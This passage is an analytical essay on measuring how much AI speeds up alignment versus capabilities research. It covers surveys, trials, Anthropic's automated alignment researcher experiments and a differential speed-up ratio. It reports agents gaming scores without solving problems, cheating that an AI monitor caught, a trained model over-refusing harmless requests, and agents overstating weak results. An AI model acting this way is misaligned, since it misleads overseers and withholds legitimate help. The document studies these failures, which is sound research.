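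| Survey | Perhaps an hour of each person's time | Too high, because people overrate the help they get | To compare teams, or to follow the same people over time |
| Usage logs and code records | Little, once an organisation keeps the records | Too high, if they count work nobody would have done without AI | To follow trends in a large organisation |

Participants' pay gives a rough idea of what trials and surveys cost. If a task in the 2025 trial took two hours on average, METR paid the developers about $74,000, or $4,600 each. METR's survey had more than twenty times as many participants, and METR paid about 70% of them an average of $200, or roughly $49,000 in total. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves. If AI makes people three times as fast, a task that takes one day with AI takes three without it, so an employer's staff need 100 extra working days to do 50 such tasks without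 AI.

Surveys are easy to repeat every few months, but the gains people report need to be adjusted downward. In the 2025 trial, developers believed that AI had cut their task time to 80% of normal when it had risen to 119%, so their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the median threefold speed-up in METR's 2026 survey by 1.5 gives a twofold speed-up. Nobody knows whether the error is still that large, and METR's own staff, who know about it, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied to the survey. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

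METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff. One of its questions is how many copies of yourself, without AI, your team would need to hire to replace you. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff about their output on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was 4, though Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. This median is hard to compare with METR's 1.4 to 2 because the questions and respondents differed.

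Logs show what people did, but not what they would have done without AI. Epoch AI had language models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to make each change by 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex code. On 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimate exceeded 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on time saved, since without AI the engineers would have built less or something else.

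Which records a study uses can matter even more. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and asked models to suggest a better next step. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Someone who saw only the first result might conclude that Claude already had better research judgment than Anthropic's staff.

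A safety organisation with 30 researchers could sensibly start with a short quarterly survey and records of finished projects. Chan and colleagues also consider staff surveys among the most straightforward measures for companies, and consider trials much more work. Small trials can then test particular doubts. METR is considering fixed tasks, so that participants can't hold back the work they most want AI for, and shorter trials with higher pay.

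Another option is to randomly assign researchers to this year's AI model or last year's, rather than to AI or no AI. Far fewer researchers would refuse, and the trial would still show how fast the tools are improving. To measure quality as well, experts could rate the finished work without knowing which model the researcher had used.

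## How to read experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

Most productivity studies look at tools that speed up a researcher who still chooses what to do next. In 2026 Anthropic published two experiments in which AI agents came up with ideas, tested them and decided what to try next. The agents outscored human researchers in both. Both experiments used outcome-gradable problems, meaning those whose solutions a computer can score automatically, so they are much weaker evidence about alignment problems that can't be scored this way.

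### Weak-to-strong supervision and its score

People may one day have to supervise AI systems on tasks that the systems do better than people. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem in which a weak AI model stands in for the people. The weak model, or teacher, labels examples, often wrongly, and researchers train a stronger model, the student, using only those labels, hoping it will outperform the teacher. In the April 2026 experiment, Wen and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with 4 billion. The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

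The score is called performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s - w}{c - w}$$

Here $w$ is the teacher's accuracy, $s$ is the student's accuracy after training on the teacher's labels, and $c$ is the student's accuracy after training on correct labels. As an invented example, suppose $w$ is 60% and $c$ is 80%. A student that reaches 64.6% then has a PGR of $4.6/20 = 0.23$, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. Each percentage point of student accuracy adds 0.05 to the PGR. If the gap between $w$ and $c$ were only 5 points, each point would add 0.2, and a few lucky answers could change the score a lot.

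Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

### How fair the comparison was

If the two researchers each worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' time. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their work would cost $16,800, before computing costs. The agents therefore cost about as much as the researchers but made much more progress.

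The agents also started from a better position than the researchers. Wen and colleagues gave them the code for the methods the researchers had tuned and let them invent new ones, while the researchers had spent their week on existing methods. The researchers' 0.23 is a fair score for well-tuned published methods, but two people trying to invent something better might have beaten it.

The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, and the best of many scores is partly luck. If 100 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03 (an invented figure), the luckiest would score about 0.075 too high. Luck on this scale can't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it is a good reason to look at results on data the agents hadn't been using to improve their scores.

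The results on such data were mixed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking code, still double the human baseline. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance on code. This method relied heavily on what the strong model could already do without training, and the strong model was much worse at judging code.

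A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic production model, produced a gain of only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method that had scored 0.78, not the one behind the 0.97, although Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of reading the production model's preferences was too crude. One failed trial isn't strong evidence that the agents' methods can't work on large models, but this experiment has so far produced no evidence that they can.

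Some agents also found ways to raise their score without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these methods, but Anthropic caught and disqualified the entries that used them. The 800 hours and $18,000 do not include the time people spent preparing the datasets, closing loopholes and inspecting the results.

A fairer test would give a new pair of researchers the same starting code, budget and unlimited scoring, and let them use ordinary AI tools. It should also record everyone's hours, including those of the people who built the test.

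### Why different starting directions helped

Because nine copies of one model tend to try the same approach first, Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few methods and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

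Duplication also makes an additional human researcher less valuable than the average one, but it is probably worse among agents because people differ in training and experience. An organisation that goes from 10 agents to 1,000 shouldn't expect 100 times as many useful ideas.

More detailed guidance had the opposite effect. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they had to choose from a list of specific ideas prepared in advance. Many of those ideas sounded good but failed in practice, and an agent committed to one of them wasted computing time.

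Giving agents different directions may not always help. For the April comparison, Wen and colleagues ran one team of nine agents with directions and one without, so luck could account for part of the difference. The August study repeated a similar comparison seven times, with agents trying to make a model resist jailbreaks. Teams whose five agents each started from a different human idea did no better than teams without human ideas. Their methods were more varied at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. One possible reason is that the August agents started from detailed proposals rather than vague directions. Another is that jailbreak research already has a few dominant methods, and agents that read the same literature end up using them whatever they start with.

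### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten kinds of misbehaviour out of small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each kind for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. Agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model, and a method counted only if it didn't significantly reduce the small model's general abilities.

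The score is the share of the safety gap that a method closes. If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the results with a geometric mean, which is low if progress on any one benchmark is low. For sycophancy, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% of the gap on the third.

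Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, give the result for each failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it "knows" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
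| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Writes differently about people because of their demographic group | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
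| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

These percentages don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general, because the benchmarks and the small models differed from one failure to the next.

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had hidden from the agents, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. General abilities suffered somewhat. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on abilities could detect only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. One version of the paper says the methods preserve general capability and the other says they "largely" preserve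 it, which fits the data better.

A separate audit used Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure, but by varying amounts. On a scale from 1 (safe) to 10, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1 in three-turn conversations. This closed 86% of the gap to a perfect score, slightly more than on the benchmarks. The deception score fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, closing 28% of the gap, although the same method had closed 82% on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception ranking did as well in the audit as the winner, so the agents' later gains on those benchmarks may reflect little real reduction in deception.

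### Agents' methods and researchers' ideas

For seven of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours per idea. In all seven cases the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and it took the agents 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. Five agents working for 6.4 hours at $4 an hour each cost $128 in model use, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. (The $4 doesn't include the chips for training.)

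However, the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. One round of feedback might have fixed several of these ideas.

People also made far fewer attempts, submitting between one and seven ideas per failure, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods. If every human idea and every agent method had been equally likely to come out best, the agents would still have had about a 77% chance of winning all seven comparisons. The result is therefore good evidence that agents can produce and test many methods cheaply, but weak evidence that a typical agent idea is better than a typical human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

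Anthropic presents the result for deception as agents closing 85% of the gap and researchers closing 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several runs, but the 20% is the average of all six human ideas, including the bad ones. The agents' best method did 20% better than the best human idea, which puts the human idea at about 68%.

Chen and colleagues ran the agents 30 times with a researcher's idea to build on and 30 times without, and the scores were similar. They suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. That seems right for choosing a method, but people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules.

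In a more realistic trial from the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours creating training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is more encouraging than the failed production trial in April. But Sonnet 5 had been optimizing its score on the same audit that produced the 65%, so a different audit might show a larger difference between the newly trained model and the released one.

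### What other groups have found

Other groups have tested agents on similar work that can be graded by its outcome, mostly post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), published in March, the best agent scored 23.2% after ten hours on one chip, while the developers' own assistant models scored 51.1%. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports newer results from November for a single base model. The best general-purpose agent scored 36.5%, and the official version of the model scored 44.8%. The two comparisons cover different sets of models, so they show only roughly how much agents have improved.

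With more time, agents have caught up completely. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents spent 104 hours training a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored slightly higher than the developer's version (48.2 against 47.9) on tests the agents didn't know about. The project cost about $12,000, or $29 per agent-hour, close to the $22 in Anthropic's April experiment. The agents mostly recombined known methods and settled early on one recipe. They checked the format of their training data but rarely checked whether the data was correct.

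Agents did far worse on research questions that have no automatic score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small, artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

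These agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done very well on the ten alignment failures, so the kind of problem probably explains much of the difference. But two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, a second model with different software made nearly all the same mistakes.

### What this changes about the supply of researchers

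On problems whose outcomes can be graded, agents can now replace many of the hours people spend thinking of methods, writing code and running experiments. This is largely the work of Iterators, the researchers whom safety teams most wanted to hire in 2024. People still need to design good measures of success and check the results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could change which researchers are scarce. If ten researchers each work 1,600 hours a year, and a project takes 40 hours to design a measure, 320 to find and test methods, and 40 to check the results, they complete 40 projects a year. If agents take over the 320 hours, the same researchers have time for 200.

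But suppose only three of the ten can design good measures. Together they have 4,800 hours a year, enough for 120 projects. An eleventh researcher who can design measures would add 40 projects a year, as many as the whole group used to complete, while one who can only test methods and check results would add none.

The August study shows that measured progress can depend heavily on the benchmark. When agents trained a model against a single prompt-injection benchmark, they closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and only 2% on a second, and they widened the gap on a third by 12%. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks also made almost no average improvement on benchmarks they hadn't optimized for. An organisation that tested only on the benchmark it optimized for would have believed it had fixed the failure.

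Chen and colleagues also had twelve agents work for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model. The submission with the highest safety score got 48, more than twice the eventual winner's 21.6, but the model had also begun to refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had foreseen this and added a check for it, which was involved in 69 of 73 rejections. Someone has to think of such checks before the agents start, and that requires knowing how models can look safe without being useful.

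Checking results is hard in other ways. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested whether AI models could find the exact steps at which a research agent had cheated, in records with a median length of over a million characters. The best model scored 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines how many of the bad steps it finds with how many of its accusations are right. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the methods in their study using an AI monitor, so the true share could be higher. (Noticing that an agent cheated somewhere is easier than finding the exact step, so the 65 doesn't show how much their monitor missed.)

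Alignment research also requires judging what a good score implies about a much more capable model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a task on which human judgement is often systematically wrong. Another such task is combining many results that share the same assumptions. Suppose ten studies each find that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and every study is wrong if it is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Agents that share a model and its training data are especially likely to make the same mistake, and producing more studies doesn't correct it.

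How much these experiments reduce the need for researchers therefore depends on how much alignment work can be graded by its outcome. Anthropic says it deliberately chose an unusually suitable problem in April and that most alignment problems are much less neat. A funder could roughly estimate the gradable share by asking two experts to judge independently, for each of 50 recent grant proposals, whether anyone could have written an adequate automatic scoring method before the work began.

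### Whether agents could design the measures too

Designing measures and checking results are also research tasks, and agents may soon learn to do them. If so, the shortage of people who are good at these tasks would be brief, and training more people might take longer than automating the work.

Agents can already build a benchmark from start to finish, but Li and colleagues found that the unaided result was poor. They asked an agent to create tests hard enough to challenge AI research agents. Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on the test the agent designed alone, which makes that test nearly useless for telling strong models apart. It scored 66% and 84% on two tests for which a person had given detailed instructions and selected the source material. A one-sentence instruction helped much less, with scores of 83% and 91%.

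The comparison is imperfect because the unaided agent chose its own subject and Li and colleagues ran it only once. They expect the results to change as models improve. AI reviewers caught many flawed tests in their experiment, including some that revealed their own answers, so agents can already do part of the checking.

Chen and colleagues propose automating more of this work, for example by having a system turn a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation, or predict which failures the next model will have. Wen and colleagues chose weak-to-strong supervision partly because a method that worked across many subjects could let researchers train agents to judge work that has no automatic score.

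Bowkis and colleagues give the best reason for doubt. Training an agent to design measures requires telling good measures from bad ones, and if people do this unreliably, the agent will learn to produce measures that merely look good to people. A flaw in such a measure would affect every method that other agents optimize against it. People make the same kinds of mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have more trouble recognizing agents' mistakes.

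The dispute is partly testable. Researchers could have an agent and an experienced person each design a set of benchmarks for the same failure, then let identical teams of agents optimize against each set. They could then compare the trained models in an audit that neither designer had seen. If the agent's benchmarks repeatedly led to models as safe as those from the person's benchmarks, there would no longer be a good reason to hire more people to design evaluations for that kind of failure. The test wouldn't settle the dispute for failures that nobody yet knows how to audit.

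## How to compare the speed-up of safety and capabilities research

AI agents do best on research that a computer can score, and capabilities research probably contains more of it than safety research does. AI could therefore leave alignment further behind even while it makes alignment researchers much faster. The number to watch is the differential speed-up, $D$, which is the speed-up of safety research divided by that of capabilities research:

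$$D = \frac{S_{\text{safety}}}{S_{\text{capabilities}}}$$

If $D$ is below 1, safety falls behind.

### What a difference in speed-up does

Suppose that 5 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety. AI makes them 1.5 times as productive and the other 95 twice as productive, a gain that Kwa considers plausible for Anthropic's researchers. $D$ is then 0.75. The safety team does the work of 7.5 unaided researchers and everyone else does the work of 190, so safety's share of effective labour falls from 5% to $7.5/197.5 \approx 3.8\%$. To get back to 5%, the company needs 6.7 safety researchers, a third more than it has. If the capabilities staff stays the same size, the company always has to multiply its safety staff by $1/D$ to keep the share constant.

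If the speed-ups are reversed, $D$ is 1.33 and safety's share rises to 6.6%. The company could then keep safety at 5% with only 3.75 researchers, although a lucky gain in safety research would be a strange reason to cut it.

$D$ also shows how much safety work gets done before capabilities reach a given level. If the next level would take four years without AI, five safety researchers would put in 20 researcher-years by then. If AI doubles the speed of capabilities research, the level arrives after two years. In that time, the five researchers, working 1.5 times as fast, do the equivalent of 15 researcher-years, again 0.75 times as much.

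METR's assessment of Anthropic includes a rough estimate of how much capabilities progress has actually sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI developing its own successors) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

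To keep up with capabilities research, safety work at Anthropic would also have to double. If the safety staff grew by a quarter over the same period (an invented figure), AI would have to make each of them 1.6 times as productive, or between 1.04 and 2.4 times across METR's range. Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for safety work.

### Why capabilities research could gain more

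A researcher trying to train models with less compute can measure success directly by checking whether the model still reaches the same benchmark score. Agents can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work, and developers can train the next agents on the same signal. Researchers have no such measure of whether a model will stay honest in situations nobody has tested. Chan and colleagues add that AI systems may hide their misbehaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether safety is improving.

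Capabilities research involves more engineering than safety research, and AI does engineering well. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to build tools for capabilities research, and they give it far more compute, which also lets them run more agents on it.

One forecast quantifies these considerations by rating five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means the factor makes it easy for AI to speed up the area. The forecaster averaged their own ratings with those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving their own somewhat more weight, and then chose a weight for each factor. The last column, calculated from the published ratings, shows how much each factor adds to the lead of capabilities research.

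| Factor | Weight | Average for safety | Average for capabilities | Effect on capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Commercial motive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by misaligned AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
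| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |

Overall, capabilities research scores 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scores highest at 7.35, and alignment theory lowest at 4.04. Pre-training needs so much compute that it scores 5.37, below three areas of safety research: interpretability, controlling untrustworthy models and testing dangerous capabilities. The forecaster concludes that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does.

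The scores can't be converted into a value of $D$, because nobody has tested how a point on this scale relates to speed. A lead of 1.24 points therefore doesn't mean that AI speeds up capabilities research 1.24 times as much. The forecaster spent about a week on the model and asks readers to take its conclusions lightly.

### How much the result depends on the weights

Since the forecast includes all 70 ratings, anyone can change the weights and recalculate.

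| Change to the weights | Safety | Capabilities | Capabilities' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.21 | 6.45 | 1.2 |
| All factors count equally | 4.34 | 7.02 | 2.7 |
| No weight on sabotage or commercial motive | 5.50 | 6.16 | 0.7 |
| Half the weight on feedback | 5.51 | 6.27 | 0.8 |
| No weight on feedback | 5.94 | 6.02 | 0.1 |
| Double the weight on compute | 5.85 | 6.00 | 0.1 |
| Half the weight on feedback and double on compute | 6.16 | 5.81 | −0.4 |

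Capabilities research stays ahead after each single change, but two of the changes nearly erase its lead. The weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety research to draw level. So the forecast depends mostly on whether good feedback helps capabilities research more than its need for compute holds it back. Someone who thinks a shortage of compute for experiments will severely limit AI-driven research could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion from the same ratings.

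Adding up the factors is also questionable. Alignment theory gets 72% of its points from needing hardly any compute, but AI can't do much for a field where nobody can recognize a good result, even if it needs little compute. Multiplying the factors instead (a weighted geometric mean) lets one very low rating greatly lower the whole score. Alignment theory's score then falls from 4.0 to 2.7, and capabilities' lead over safety grows from 1.2 to 1.6 points.

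The ratings are probably a bigger source of error than the weights. They date from around the time of Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than today's models. Safety research averages only 3.4 for feedback, but agents have since made measurable progress on ten alignment failures in small models. If that average rose to 5, capabilities' lead would shrink to 0.8.

### Why safety research could gain more

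In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. In "number-go-up" research, people use a score to tell whether something worked. In normal science, they run experiments and argue about the results. In conceptual research, they mostly have to think about whether an argument is right.

Carlsmith classes much of alignment research as normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. AI could automate that part first and then help with conceptual work, for example by testing methods for supervising AI or for detecting whether a model is deceiving its overseers. If that works, a low $D$ for alignment theory might be temporary. But Carlsmith warns that there may not be enough time for this, and that companies may not invest enough staff, money and compute. Conceptual tools would be much less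 useful if they arrived after capabilities had advanced far ahead.

Carlsmith also points out that evaluation problems slow the automation of capabilities research and of other sciences. Companies will therefore work hard to solve them, and safety researchers can use the solutions. This is a good reason to doubt that the gap in feedback will stay as wide as it is now, though a method for checking chemistry or code may not work for checking whether a model is trustworthy.

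The amount of compute that experiments need also favours safety. Most published safety research doesn't require frontier models, so extra labour is less likely to end up waiting for chips. If progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, the effect can be large. Redwood Research's estimate that doubling the pace of AI progress takes a fivefold gain in productivity implies an exponent of 0.43. With an invented exponent of 0.8 for safety and the speed-ups from the first example,

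$$D_{\text{progress}} = \frac{1.5^{0.8}}{2^{0.43}} \approx \frac{1.38}{1.35} \approx 1.03$$

Safety research would keep pace with capabilities research even though its researchers gained less from AI. If the exponent were 0.43 for both, the ratio would be 0.88. $D$ can therefore differ depending on whether it is measured in labour or progress, and anyone who reports it should say which.

Small safety teams tend to have long lists of untried ideas, as the Anthropic researchers who ran the first automated alignment experiment did. Such teams can use extra AI labour immediately, while a large capabilities team may already have tried its best ideas.

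*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes this from inside one project, which tries to split a neural network into parts that people can understand. The team spent most of its time running more than 20 variants of its training method on toy models with different settings, studying the results and running more. Agents could take over most of that loop. The post estimated that better tools would make the work 3 to 5 times as fast as a year earlier, even with no further progress in AI models.

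Two months later, an update cut the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the measures of success had become less clear. The estimates are old and come from one project, but the reason for the change matters because alignment researchers use a lot of toy problems. A study that used only toy problems would have overestimated the speed-up by a factor of two or more.

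Companies can also direct AI labour to safety. The ten-area forecast suggests using each new model only for safety research during its first month. Suppose a new model arrives every four months and makes researchers 20% faster. Safety researchers would then be 20% ahead for a quarter of the time, which would raise $D$ by about 5% on average. This increase helps but is much too small to make up for a $D$ of 0.75.

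### Speeding up the skills that alignment needs

Some safety researchers want to make AI better at the skills alignment most depends on, such as philosophical reasoning. In a 2026 forum debate, a critic replied that capabilities research needs many of the same skills. AI systems are bad at messy conceptual questions and at tasks without a known right answer, and an AI that improved at these might also design better architectures. The critic's example was the instruction to "think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers but led to today's reasoning models.

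A defender of the idea answered that training on one type of task often doesn't generalize far, and that companies already work so hard on AI research skills that outsiders would add little. Philosophy gets little attention, so a modest effort there could make a difference. This argument seems stronger for narrow interventions, such as a dataset of philosophical discussions, than for new training techniques that any company could reuse.

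If better conceptual reasoning made safety research 20% faster and capabilities research 5% faster, $D$ would rise by about 14%. But capabilities would also reach each level about 5% sooner, leaving less time for anything AI can't speed up, such as passing laws or negotiating treaties. The critic thinks this lost time outweighs the gain, while someone who expects technical research to matter most would readily accept it.

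The critic also objected that a lack of trust may limit AI's use in alignment research before a lack of skill does. If people can't tell whether an AI is aligned, they can't safely hand it alignment research, however good it is at philosophy. The defender replied that current models are aligned well enough for gains in skill to be useful, and that newer models already help much more with experimental alignment work. Both could be right at different times, in which case $D$ might rise for a while, then fall once the most capable models can't be trusted without heavy checking.

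### When compute matters more than headcount

As agents do more of the research, headcount becomes a worse measure of how much work each side does. In the table below, a company again has 5 safety researchers out of 100, and safety gets 6% of the agents' work. All the numbers are invented, and total work is the sum of what people and agents do.

| Agents do the work of | Safety's share of all work | With twice the safety staff | With twice the share of agents |
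|---|---|---|---|
| 50 researchers | 5.3% | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 900 researchers | 5.9% | 6.4% | 11.3% |

While agents do little, hiring five more safety people helps more than doubling safety's share of the agents. The order reverses once agents do the work of about 77 researchers. (This assumes that five people can direct that many agents and check their results, which may well fail long before 900.)

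Anthropic has published a first figure of this kind. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety accounted for about 6% of the company's research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and AI-driven research for about 12%. The table above requires the share of AI-driven research that was about safety, which could be anywhere between zero and half based on these figures.

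According to IT之家, Anthropic warns that safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't measure how much effort goes into safety overall. For example, if training runs took 60% of the compute that week (again an invented figure), safety's 6% would be 15% of the rest. One week is also a short sample, since starting one large training run could change the percentages a lot.

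Chan and colleagues think companies could report their distribution of compute fairly easily, because they already track it closely. But they consider this information very sensitive, because it would reveal companies' resources to competitors. They suggest confidential reporting to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. To compare safety with capabilities research, the reports would have to separate compute for agents from compute for training and experiments, and divide each by purpose.

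### What companies could measure

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams. No company appears to have published a comparison since then. The measures Anthropic introduced in September cover how much research AI leads, how well people oversee its agents and where compute goes, but they do not compare the speed-up of safety and capabilities teams. Four of the 14 measures Chan and colleagues proposed are most relevant to this comparison.

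| Measure | Feasibility, according to Chan and colleagues | Main weakness for estimating $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on safety tasks and on capabilities tasks | High | Few safety tasks exist, and a score isn't a speed |
| Randomised comparisons of people, AI and both together | Moderate | Skilled participants are expensive, and results are hard to compare over time |
| Staff surveys by team | High | People misjudge their own gains |
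| Headcount by team | Moderate to high | Numbers also change with funding and strategy |

Task scores are easy to collect because companies already run such tests, but most existing tests cover software engineering, so someone would first have to write more tasks in areas such as interpretability. One can then compare safety and capabilities tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. Suppose that length is eight hours for capabilities tasks and four hours for safety tasks, and that both double every four months. Safety then lags by four months, which is easier to interpret than a difference between 60% on one test and 40% on another.

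Randomised comparisons provide the best evidence of cause and effect. Chan and colleagues propose having people, AI systems and mixed teams do the same tasks under fixed rules for working together. They warn that the gap between the groups depends on the participants' skill, so a study that used experienced capabilities engineers and junior safety researchers would confuse the effect of seniority with the effect of field.

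Surveys are more useful here than for measuring speed-ups in general, because some errors cancel out. If safety staff report a gain of 2.25 times and capabilities staff one of 3 times, $D$ is 0.75 whether both groups are accurate or both overstate their gains by half. But the two groups' errors may differ. Safety researchers may be more aware than others that people overrate AI's help, and so report smaller gains, as METR's own staff did. This would make $D$ look too low.

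The wording and size of a survey also matter. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Comparing teams makes the samples even smaller, since a safety team may have only 20 members. Researchers should also ask about value and speed separately, as METR did, because one team may use AI mainly to do extra work of little value.

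Turning $D$ into a share of effective labour requires headcount, although headcount doesn't itself measure a speed-up. Chan and colleagues would leave product and business staff out of the count. A shrinking safety team is ambiguous, because the company may have automated some of the team's work or may care less about safety.

All of these figures would come from companies that have an interest in how the numbers look. Chan and colleagues suggest letting outside organisations collect some of the data with standard questions, which would also make companies easier to compare.

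### A study of both fields

A usable study could start with a random sample of real tasks from recent projects in each field. These might include reproducing a result, finding the cause of a failed training run, designing an experiment or judging whether a paper's conclusion holds. Researchers would work on tasks from their own field, because AI helps people more with unfamiliar material and would otherwise seem more useful than it is.

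Matching the tasks on length, difficulty and compute makes the comparison fairer. But matching them on how easily they can be scored would remove the most likely cause of a difference. Suppose AI makes scorable work 3 times as fast and other work 1.2 times as fast in both fields, and that 40% of safety work and 80% of capabilities work is scorable. The speed-ups are then

$$\frac{1}{0.4/3 + 0.6/1.2} \approx 1.58 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1}{0.8/3 + 0.2/1.2} \approx 2.31$$

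so $D$ is 0.68. A study with perfectly matched tasks would find a $D$ of 1. The random sample is therefore the right basis for estimating $D$, and matched pairs can then help explain it.

Next, the study would randomly assign each task to a new model or an older one. Bowley (2026) argues in *METR's developer productivity research* that a comparison with no AI may no longer be practical because everyone already uses AI. An open-weight model is the best choice for the older one because anyone can download and keep it, so no company can withdraw it.

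This design measures how $D$ changes from one model to the next, not how $D$ compares with a world without AI. The changes multiply, so if each of three successive models speeds up safety work only 0.9 times as much as capabilities work, $D$ falls to $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$ of its starting value.

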